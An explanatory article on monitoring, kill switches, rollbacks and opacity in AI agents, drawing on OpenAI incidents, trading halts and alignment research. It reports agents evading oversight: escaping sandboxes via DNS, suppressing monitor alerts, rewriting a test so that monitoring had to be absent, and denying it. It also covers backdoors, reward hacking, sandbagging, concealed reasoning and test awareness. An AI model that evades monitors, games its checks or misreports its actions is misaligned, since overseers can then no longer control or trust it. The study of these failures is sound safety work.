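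OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) treats monitoring as a way to measure a model's behaviour as well as to catch incidents. It lists monitoring in training and deployment alongside fixed tests and deliberate attempts to provoke failures. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed the long-running model's persistence in getting around restrictions, which shows why a developer might want all of these methods.

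### What it cost

In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. The figure varied considerably by type of work, and it predates the system described in October, so it may be different now.

Anthropic's final filter for questions about weapons adds only about 1% to costs, but it looks for just a few subjects in a conversation. OpenAI's monitors have to follow long sequences of actions and check whether those actions fit the task, which often takes a capable model. The difference in cost is large enough that a developer should not base a budget for monitoring agents on the cost of a text filter.

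A developer could save money by using a smaller model as the reviewer, but it would probably miss more cases. When OpenAI tested its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, those based on Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on Terra or Luna, two other GPT-5.6 models. Part of the difference came from OpenAI having written the monitoring instructions for Sol. The company published no detection rates, so outsiders can't calculate how much extra protection the more capable monitor provides.

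The overhead does not include the cost of interrupted research. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It examined each kind of work separately before allowing that work to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of work on Astra. OpenAI describes the result as "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total.

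Monitoring accounts for only part of these delays. During the two-week pause, OpenAI was also strengthening its sandboxes and testing them against attack. According to the newsletter thezvi, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company was slowing training because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI might have paused for that reason even if its monitors had been complete. A second pause, of 11 days, followed an escape in September and ended on 1 October. The monitors had detected that escape, and OpenAI used the pause to improve containment.

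### Would it have caught the incident?

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the behaviour it had recorded in July. In this simulation, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the real incident. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene "well before our models were able to access external services", The Tribune reported.

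This is the company's own reconstruction, and Diario TI notes that no one has published an independent check of it. OpenAI also built the current monitors after studying the incident, so the replay is an easier test than an unfamiliar escape would be. The replay does show that the records contained enough information for an automated system to detect the problem.

The lead time also depends on which event counts as the first escape. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the public internet on 8 July, about three days before the breach, and took control of the machine hosting their sandbox on 9 July. A lead of just over 30 hours seems to fit the 9 July event better. If so, some agents had already been on the internet for a day or more when the simulated alert arrived, though they had not yet broken into Hugging Face.

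An early alert also has to reach someone who will stop the test. The June alert reached staff two weeks before the breach, and they let the test continue. OpenAI has since adopted rules on when to pause, which should make staff less likely to do that again. The September escape is better evidence than the replay because it was a real event, which the monitors flagged within minutes and a person then began to review.

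### False alarms and night-time alerts

OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that the most severe alerts would page staff at any hour. In October, Diario TI described a more limited arrangement in which only alerts from the most advanced training runs can page staff at night and other alerts wait for working hours. OpenAI has switched off paging for internal Codex traffic because of false alarms.

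As with filters, even a low false positive rate can produce more alerts than people can handle. If the monitors sent staff 100 false alerts a day, one would arrive about every 14 minutes. Staff would probably start to ignore them, most quickly at night.

The schedule leaves a gap in the kind of work where the Hugging Face incident began. If agents escaped from an evaluation at 6 p.m. on a Friday and the alert waited until 9 a.m. on Monday, staff would see it 63 hours later. That is twice the lead time OpenAI reported for its replay. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would help close this gap by automatically pausing the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

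METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, tested the monitoring system as it stood before the expansion and found gaps in its coverage. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of them.

### The version for customers

Customers who build agents on OpenAI's models get a different version of the monitoring. It covers only models above OpenAI's critical threshold for cyber ability, and only when they use tools. When it flags a case, it can stop the conversation and send an alert to the customer's own software. OpenAI's staff do not routinely review flagged cases.

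The protection depends on how the customer connects to the model, as OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of technical documentation, explains:

| How the customer connects | Does OpenAI monitor the agent? | Can the system stop it automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses, the newer interface, with a supported way of continuing a conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Responses without one | Yes, and the customer can receive alerts | No |
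| Chat Completions, an older interface | No, though other safety checks apply | No |

Suppose the shop's assistant runs on a covered model but uses Chat Completions because the shop built its original chatbot that way. The shop would have to move its software to the newer interface to get the monitoring. If it wanted the automatic stop, it would also have to choose a supported way of continuing conversations.

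Even then, the shop could lose money, because the monitoring runs alongside the agent without delaying it, and a refund may have gone out before the system finds a problem. Stopping the conversation does not reverse earlier steps, and OpenAI offers no general way to resume it afterwards. The shop would have to check its own records to see what the agent had already done. OpenAI therefore advises customers to keep human approval for important actions.

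The monitor may also have less of a conversation to work from when OpenAI has agreed not to retain a customer's data. Alerts for these customers may not even include a category explaining the concern. A company with confidential data has good reason to want this agreement, but it will then need to keep better records of its own.

### How Anthropic's monitoring compares

Anthropic also monitors the agents its staff use. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) summarises Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which uses data up to 15 July. An automated system reviewed records of internal use after the work was done. A separate monitor searched the training data for signs of cheating. Like OpenAI, Anthropic did not train its models against that monitor.

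Anthropic used weaker models to monitor stronger ones. This probably saves computation, but OpenAI's comparison of Sol with Terra and Luna suggests that weaker monitors may also find fewer problems. Anthropic says its monitors covered most high-risk internal use, though it published no percentages.

Anthropic reviewed a random 0.2% of some of its traffic. By the same calculation, a problem would have to occur about 1,150 times for the sample to have a 90% chance of including it, compared with 45 times at OpenAI's rate of 5%. Sampling was also the only review this traffic received, whereas OpenAI uses its sample as a backup for its probes.

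The sampled traffic included cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models had gained access to real systems without permission. As at OpenAI, agents caused serious incidents in tests that were monitored less than ordinary internal work. Both companies had given priority to monitoring agents in use, although an agent in a cybersecurity test is told to attack something and may have fewer safeguards.

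Outside reviewers also found gaps in Anthropic's coverage and slow human review. In October, METR examined Anthropic's August report and agreed that the risk from its models was low. METR attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards. If that is right, Anthropic will need better monitoring as its models become more capable.

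## How is a running system stopped?

A monitor's alert changes nothing until a person or program acts on it. A circuit breaker connects the alert to an action. It has four parts: a signal to measure, a threshold for that signal, an action to take when the signal passes the threshold, and a rule for restarting.

In the online shop's breaker, the signal is the total refunded in the past hour and the threshold is €5,000. If hourly refunds peaked at €3,800 last year, just after Christmas, that threshold would rarely interrupt legitimate business. But a thief who took €1,000 an hour on a quiet night would never reach it, so the shop would also want a lower threshold at night.

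The action does not have to be a complete stop.

| Action | In the shop | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The assistant takes no further steps until someone has looked | Every customer waits |
| Reduce permissions | The assistant loses the refund tool but still answers questions | It may cause similar losses with another tool, such as discounts |
| Switch to a fallback | Staff handle refunds by hand | There may not be enough staff |
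| Roll back | The shop restores last week's model or system prompt | The older version has its own faults, and the refunds already paid are still gone |

The restart rule is easy to forget. Breakers in ordinary software often reset themselves after a short wait, letting a few trial requests through first. This suits an overloaded server, which recovers when left alone, but a thief can wait for the reset. The shop should therefore require a named person to find out why the breaker tripped before turning refunds back on. EU law requires a stop control for high-risk systems, but this covers only the action, so an owner still has to work out the other three parts.

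### Can the stop come in time?

Wallich and Douglas (2026) offer a test of whether a harm is containable, meaning that someone can stop it after it has begun. It is containable if it takes longer to occur than detection and response together:

time to harm > time to detect + time to respond

Suppose the shop needs 15 minutes to notice a problem with its assistant and 30 minutes to stop it. If the assistant wrongly cancels an order, staff have time to reinstate it before the shop resells the goods four hours later. But they can't contain a refund that reaches a thief's account within seconds, so the shop needs a guardrail that checks refunds before they go out.

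A breaker that is too slow to prevent the first harm can still limit the ones that follow. If a thief collects €4,000 an hour, the shop loses about €3,000 in those 45 minutes (4,000 × 0.75), but it keeps whatever the thief would have taken afterwards. The test should use the slowest response time, so a shop that responds in five minutes during the day and nine hours at night should assume nine hours.

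### The September 20 incident

OpenAI's monitors quickly caught an agent's escape on 20 September 2026, but the company took hours to stop the training run. According to DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish news article based on OpenAI's report, the agent's task was to identify the author of a blog post from biographical details and clues in the text. When its search tool did not find enough, the agent tried Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo directly, but the sandbox sent most web traffic to an offline store of saved pages.

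The agent then found a gap in how the sandbox handled DNS, the system that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. The sandbox allowed some real lookups, and the agent used them to send questions to an outside chatbot. It first asked for the capital of France and received "Paris". It then sent 18 more questions, 14 containing clues about the blogger and four about ways to search or reach the web. It never identified the blogger, and told the user so.

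| Time on 20 September | Event | Minutes since the first outside reply |
|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | The outside chatbot answers | 0 |
| 10:02 | The monitoring system raises an alert at the highest priority | 12 |
| 10:05 | A member of staff acknowledges the alert | 15 |
| 12:34 | Staff end the run by hand | 164 |

Other accounts put the alert at about 15 minutes and the start of human review three minutes later. In either version, detection took up a small part of the total time. About 90% of the time passed after a person had seen the alert. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, the delay occurred because the run did not stop automatically, as OpenAI had expected it to, and because there was confusion about whether to stop it at all.

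OpenAI's August rules gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the activity, but the run continued for almost five times as long.

The first contact with the chatbot was not containable by Wallich and Douglas's test, because the answer came back long before any alert. Only a stricter sandbox could have prevented it. A slower harm, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, could have been contained even with September's response time if the alert had come as early as it did in OpenAI's replay. The September delay mattered most for harms that would take between about 15 minutes and two and three-quarter hours, which OpenAI could have prevented if the automatic stop had worked.

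### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first closed the route the agent had used. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, OpenAI restricted DNS lookups to a short list of domains and record types and added blocks at two independent levels, either of which should be enough to prevent the same escape. It also began adding detectors for unusual DNS activity. The existing detector had not covered the environment where the agent was running.

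A search of past records found other cases of agents reaching outside services through DNS. The monitoring system had underrated the severity of some. In several, the outside service had replied that it was closed, and the system took this as evidence that the agent had no internet access, even though the reply had come from outside. DonanımHaber reports that OpenAI has also started testing the whole chain from alert to response.

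Mediafax reports that OpenAI will not put the model involved back into training and that it planned a new run with additional alignment measures and tests. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI cut the models off from the internet when it resumed training. OpenAI has since written that it considers this the responsible way to train its most advanced models for now.

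On 9 November, OpenAI announced a central circuit breaker called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job, such as a training run or an evaluation, gets an identification number when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the software that runs the model, which checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitor cancels the number through Control Room, and the software then refuses any further requests from that job.

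The stop takes effect within 35 seconds. There is a delay because the software stores recent permissions for a short time to avoid checking each of a very large number of requests afresh. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

Control Room suits a retrofit because it does not need a stop function in each experiment. Research teams write their own code and change it often, but nearly all of it gets model output through a few shared programs. OpenAI put the check in those programs, so it covers every job that uses them, including jobs with faulty code. According to Diario TI, OpenAI also continually searches for jobs that bypass the check.

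Depending on how serious a problem is, the monitoring system can also send the stop order itself, without waiting for a person. This addresses the confusion of September more directly than the 35-second limit does, because staff may still need a long time to decide. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Adding the 30 minutes staff have to decide and the 35 seconds for Control Room brings the total to just over an hour, and Control Room accounts for about 1% of it. The automatic pause that OpenAI was still developing in October would enforce the 30-minute limit on staff decisions.

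If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses every request until the service returns, which engineers call failing closed. An attacker therefore cannot keep an agent running by disabling the breaker, but a single fault can halt all the research that depends on Control Room. The Insider reports that failing closed already applied to research on the most advanced models at launch and would extend to the rest within days.

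The evidence for Control Room comes from OpenAI. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops followed false alarms. CIOL also notes that a cancelled job may keep running, although it can get nothing more from a model. If an agent has already started a program that copies files, the copying could continue. In a commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, who runs the security company Pillar Security, advises companies to check that they can withdraw an agent's login credentials as well as end its work. His company has a commercial interest in such tests, but his advice addresses the risk that a cancelled job keeps running.

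### Knight Capital

Financial firms had to learn to stop automated systems well before AI companies did. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million after its software ran out of control for 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in an October 2013 order.

Knight used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The program still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares for the customer. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked.

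In July 2012, Knight installed a new function that reused the switch that activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the installation. When the market opened on 1 August, the switch activated the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending orders. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while handling 212 customer orders.

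Knight had several chances to stop sooner. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit. This gave Knight the signal and threshold for a circuit breaker, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders.

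The firm also had no written procedure for such an emergency. Its technicians looked for the fault while the program was still trading. At one point they attempted a rollback by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The earlier version contained the dangerous function, Power Peg, and customer orders began to activate it on those servers too. A company that plans to roll back an AI system should check that the old version is safe with the tools and data the system uses now.

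### Trading halts and the rush before them

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers that respond to prices. American exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988, after share prices fell by more than a fifth on one day in October 1987. Under the current rules, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, pauses trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% pauses it again, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. Late in the afternoon, only the 20% rule applies.

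Exchanges added breakers for individual stocks after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when some shares lost nearly all their value within minutes and then recovered. Each stock must now trade within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. It restarts with an auction, which collects orders and sets one price for them, rather than with whichever order arrives first.

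The prospect of a trading halt can also make a fall in prices worse. Investors who expect a halt to stop them selling may sell early, which pushes prices towards the threshold that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Subrahmanyam described it in a theoretical model in 1994. In October 1997, American exchanges paused trading for half an hour after a sharp fall. When they reopened, prices fell to the next threshold in under 30 minutes, and the market closed early.

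China had a more extreme experience. From January 2016, a 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index passed both thresholds. On 7 January it fell 5% within about a quarter of an hour of opening, then reached 7% within a couple of minutes after the pause. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days, citing the magnet effect.

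China's market was already falling, so it's unclear how much the rule added to the fall. The two thresholds were also unusually close together, which gave investors good reason to expect a closure once trading resumed. American markets halted four times in March 2020 at the 7% threshold and never reached the next one, at 13%. A working group of exchanges and financial firms later concluded that those halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The magnet effect therefore seems to depend on the rule's design, including how far apart its thresholds are.

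For an AI system, the nearest equivalent is a person or an agent that knows the threshold. A thief who learns of the shop's €5,000 limit could rush to collect refunds before they stop, or stay just below the limit. OpenAI's long-running model disguised a login credential to get past a scanner, which suggests that an agent might adapt in a similar way. This is a reason to keep thresholds out of the agent's prompts and to use more than one signal. However, nobody has shown that agents speed up as a halt approaches.

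### Going back to an earlier version

OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after an update made the model sycophantic. The updated model, fully released on 25 April 2025, flattered users excessively and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published a week later, OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the influence of the signals that kept sycophancy in check.

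OpenAI had a signal to stop before the release, when some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the model. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it went ahead. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

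OpenAI could do this because it had kept the earlier model and controlled every copy in ChatGPT. Even so, it restored the old version gradually to avoid new faults. The quick change to the prompt was a useful temporary measure, and the shop could make one just as easily. The shop could restore an older model only if its supplier still offered one, so it should ask in advance how long old versions stay available.

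An older version can have a milder form of the same fault. The forum post *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that GPT-4o remained a major cause of delusions and other harm to users after the rollback. The post is an admittedly hurried critique and does not establish how often this happened. But a rollback only removes what the update added, so the shop would need other safeguards for problems that existed before it.

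### Records and reversible actions

Stopping the assistant or rolling it back does not undo what it has already done. If the shop stops it while 40 conversations are in progress, staff will need the payment and order logs to work out which customers are still owed a refund.

The shop can also make more of its actions reversible. It could hold each refund for an hour before sending the money, which would give staff time to prevent a loss. By the earlier figures, the shop needs 45 minutes to detect and stop a problem, so an hour would be just long enough during the day. At night the hold would have to last until staff returned. Honest customers would wait longer for their money, but a refund usually takes days to appear on a card anyway.

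The shop could avoid a halt between a cancellation and its refund by grouping such steps so that its software completes all of them or none.

### Fallbacks and runtime assurance

A fallback helps only if it can do the work at the moment of the switch. On 19 July 2026, maintenance disabled one of the databases behind OpenAI's identity service. ilert's *Postmortem Library*, a software vendor's collection of incident summaries, reports that the remaining capacity could not handle the full load. The automatic switch did not redirect enough traffic, and ChatGPT and Codex were partly unavailable until engineers rerouted traffic by hand. If the shop falls back on a team of five people, it should find out how many refund requests they can handle on a busy day.

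Robotics has a more rigorous version of the fallback, called runtime assurance. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller runs the machine in normal conditions. A second, much simpler controller has been verified by engineers, and a third component switches to it before the machine reaches a state it could not recover from. The complex controller can then be a learned model whose behaviour nobody fully understands, because safety depends on the simple controller and the switch.

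Suppose a warehouse robot's simple controller does nothing except brake. The distance it needs is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *v* is the robot's speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is the rate at which they slow the robot. At 2 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking of 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 1 metre for the delay and 2 metres to stop. The switch must therefore happen at least 3 metres from an obstacle. At twice the speed it must happen at 10 metres. This is the containability test in terms of distance, and engineers can calculate the threshold instead of guessing it.

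Updating the complex part can break this arrangement. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) studied upgrades to the skills of a simulated robot arm. Before activating a new version, their system checked, among other things, whether rollback, fallback and safe stopping would still work. It also ran the new version in the background without control of the arm, which revealed 40% of the faults that isolated testing had missed.

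Over six rounds of upgrades, installing every new version directly gave a task success rate of 72.9%, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With the checks, the success rate was 67.4% and no activation was unsafe. Even with the checks, rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of cases where the arm's behaviour drifted after an upgrade. These results come from simulation, where a failed rollback does no physical damage.

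Runtime assurance is harder to apply to a language model because no one has an equation that defines a safe conversation. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) adapts the idea by using a second model to check each proposed reply against a set of rules and the course of the conversation. The software can then block the reply, request another or redirect the conversation. The researchers used this method for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools, and report that it reduced drift into unwanted behaviour. They don't claim an absolute guarantee, because the second model can be wrong about a situation and social rules are difficult to define precisely.

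The shop has an easier task because its fallback doesn't need to hold a conversation. It could replace the assistant with a menu that shows the status of an order, explains the returns policy and passes everything else to staff. Programmers can test every path through such a menu, and if the menu has no access to the refund tool, it can't issue fraudulent refunds.

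## Why does opacity make retrofitting hard?

Programmers can test every path through a fixed menu because they wrote each one. A language model's behavior comes instead from billions of parameters set during training, and researchers can explain only small parts of how those parameters produce a reply. An engineer who adds a safeguard to a model therefore lacks several things that ordinary software usually provides.

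Suppose the online shop's payment software sends some refunds twice. An engineer can check each part of the software against its specification to find the one that is failing, then follow the program step by step to the line that sends the second payment. After correcting that line, she can look up and test the other parts that depend on it. Real software often falls short of this ideal, as it did at Knight Capital, but investigators could still trace that firm's losses to one function and one server.

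If the shop's assistant promises refunds to people who aren't owed them, the engineer has much less information to work with. No line of code contains the mistake. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave, but not what any particular parameter should do. Training the model to stop making the mistake may also change its replies on other subjects.

### A fault that nobody has located

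In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened the systems that monitor its models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes both cases. In one, a researcher asked an agent to gather staff feedback from Slack without posting anything there. When a monitor stalled, the agent first reasoned that the ban on posting did not cover automatic safety alerts. It then reversed itself and told a second agent to suppress the alerts. The second agent emptied the lists of people who receive them, so the monitor kept recording problems but notified nobody.

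In the other case, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had instructions never to disable the monitor. It passed part of the job to a second agent and loosened the requirement to "as appropriate". Both agents treated this as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that checked for monitoring with one that required monitoring to be absent. When the user asked whether the monitor was gone, Astra denied removing it.

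OpenAI could read what both agents had written and done, but said it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation". The models may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may have a tendency to evade it. Clearer instructions might solve the first problem but not the second. OpenAI plans to run paired tests, restart the agents many times from the same point, and probe their activations. Restarting an agent shows how often it makes the same choice, but not what causes that choice.

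### A narrow change with broad effects

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) shows that a small change to a model can affect its behavior in unrelated areas. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as harmful advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

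When the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a security class, the misaligned answers almost disappeared, so the flawed code was not enough to cause them by itself. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly supply bad code. Someone checking the training data for offensive content would have found only computer programs.

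The researchers also trained a version to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. It gave misaligned answers to other questions almost exclusively when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have passed the model.

Researchers later found part of the cause. OpenAI reported that training on incorrect answers could also cause broad misalignment, and that an internal feature drove it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many simpler patterns that people can try to label. One pattern was most active on text about villains and other morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in an affected model. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

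The reversal may be harder when the behaviour depends on context. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. After learning to cheat, the model also began to deceive and to sabotage safety work. In one test, it tried 12% of the time to weaken code meant to detect cheating. Standard safety training made it behave well in ordinary chats, but some of the misalignment remained when it worked as an agent. The shop could miss the same problem if it checked a repaired model only by chatting with it.

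Misalignment does not always spread from cheating to other behavior. When the Anthropic researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but became much less misaligned elsewhere. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a forum discussion, quotes researchers who looked for emergent misalignment in another training run and found none, possibly because successful cheating was very rare in that run.

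Few developers would deliberately train a product on flawed code, but a company that fine-tunes a model to fix one behaviour still has to test for changes in behaviours that seem unrelated to it.

### Reading the chain of thought

A model's chain of thought seems to offer a way around this opacity. It is in ordinary language, so a monitor can read it without anyone understanding the model's parameters. It can also reveal a purpose that an agent's actions leave unclear, such as whether the agent edited a test file to correct a mistake or to make its own faulty code pass.

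OpenAI tested this in 2025 on reasoning models it was training to solve coding problems. BGR's *Frontier AI like o3-mini can cheat to achieve goals and then lie* reports that GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating, some as blunt as "Let's hack". In the underlying paper, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a monitor that could read the reasoning caught 95% of two common kinds of cheating, while one that saw only the actions caught 60%.

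The researchers then lowered the model's reward whenever the monitor found an intention to cheat. OpenAI reported that, in this experiment, the models learned to hide their intent.

In a simplified example, an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 30% of the time, cheating succeeds 90% of the time, and success earns a reward of 1. The developer subtracts 1 whenever the model's reasoning mentions cheating.

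| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 0.9 |

If a developer penalizes a model during training whenever a monitor flags it for cheating, training can teach the model to cheat without being flagged. The monitor's alerts would fall, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the penalty had worked. OpenAI keeps its monitors' alerts out of the reward for this reason.

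BGR attributes the concealment to monitoring itself, but OpenAI's summary attributes it to the penalty. The difference matters because a developer can monitor a model without penalising its reasoning. In 2026, however, OpenAI found a model whose reasoning became less informative when monitored, even without such a penalty.

### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports a "substantial decrease" in how much Astra's chain of thought reveals. OpenAI acknowledges the limits of this evidence, which comes largely from adversarial tests in which the model was told to misbehave or evade a monitor. In the table, Sol is the earlier GPT-5.6 model.

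| What OpenAI told Astra to do | Monitor that read only the reasoning | Monitor with access to actions as well |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a planted target, after learning that its reasoning was monitored | Missed some attacks | Caught every attack |
| Escape a sandbox secretly | Missed some escapes, mostly after short reasoning | Caught every escape |
| Sabotage a copy of OpenAI's systems | Missed far more than with Sol | A highly sensitive monitor missed almost none |
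| Answer questions badly on purpose and hide it | Caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for Sol | OpenAI's first-layer language-model monitor caught almost none |

In the first of these tests, OpenAI told Astra about the monitor but did not ask it to hide anything. Astra still wrote much less reasoning, and some successful attacks included none. A monitor that reads actions can make up for the missing reasoning when an action is plainly harmful. It is much less useful when an agent deliberately does poor work, because the result looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra secretly underperforming.

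Astra's reasoning was also less informative in ordinary tests, where nobody encouraged evasion, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes almost nothing. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, most of the gap with Sol closed. Monitors that read only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol, but not always for reassuring reasons. In one test both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them less skilfully.

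OpenAI also measured how well models can follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Only months earlier, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* had reported a rate of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. That test used longer reasoning, which is harder to control, so the figures are not directly comparable. The earlier research also found that reinforcement learning reduced this control, whereas Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning.

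Astra apparently still can't disguise long reasoning as something else. When OpenAI asked it to solve difficult maths problems secretly while writing software, a monitor that read everything detected the extra work whenever Astra solved one. But Astra needs less written reasoning than Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that, without writing any steps, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

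OpenAI has not found the cause of Astra's greater control. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly, and it does not attribute the change to the model's architecture. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, a later OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra attributed the decline in visible reasoning partly to architecture, along with training methods and the wish to save computation. The two accounts may be compatible, because a model can write less without gaining more control over what it writes. The study also found that models with more control were not always better at evading monitors.

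The decline appears to be continuing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the next Astra model is better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak said such monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

A retrofitted monitor can therefore become less effective even though nobody has changed it. If the shop's supplier replaces the model, the monitor may receive shorter and vaguer reasoning from the first day. Customers may also see less of the model's reasoning than the supplier does. When AISI used OpenAI's customer interface, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

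### When a model recognises the test

After repairing a model, a developer usually reruns a fixed set of tests. A good result is weaker evidence that the repair worked if the model can detect the tests and behaves differently during them.

A model may behave better when it is being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions, and the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But The Decoder reported that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed signs of test awareness from the model's reasoning, and less common when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

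In December 2026, however, OpenAI reported that models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures from the study, by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared how six models behaved in a test called "Respecting Warnings" and in similar situations in anonymised Codex records. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

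The models' guesses about what the test measured seem to explain part of the gap. The models succeeded in 46.1% of attempts overall. The rate was 61.3% when a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because it took the warning for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen note that they could match tests to real cases only roughly, and six models are a small sample.

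A model that recognizes a test can therefore look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Still, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so a developer could use such a test to compare two versions of a model, but not to predict how often either will fail with customers.

Comparisons are less reliable when the developer has trained the model to avoid the fault being tested. Astra scored almost perfectly on a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. The AI newsletter Transformer reported that Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the incident, said this looked like "whack-a-mole". AISI's simulation supports his concern. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so AISI could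 not say how it would act in a real setting.

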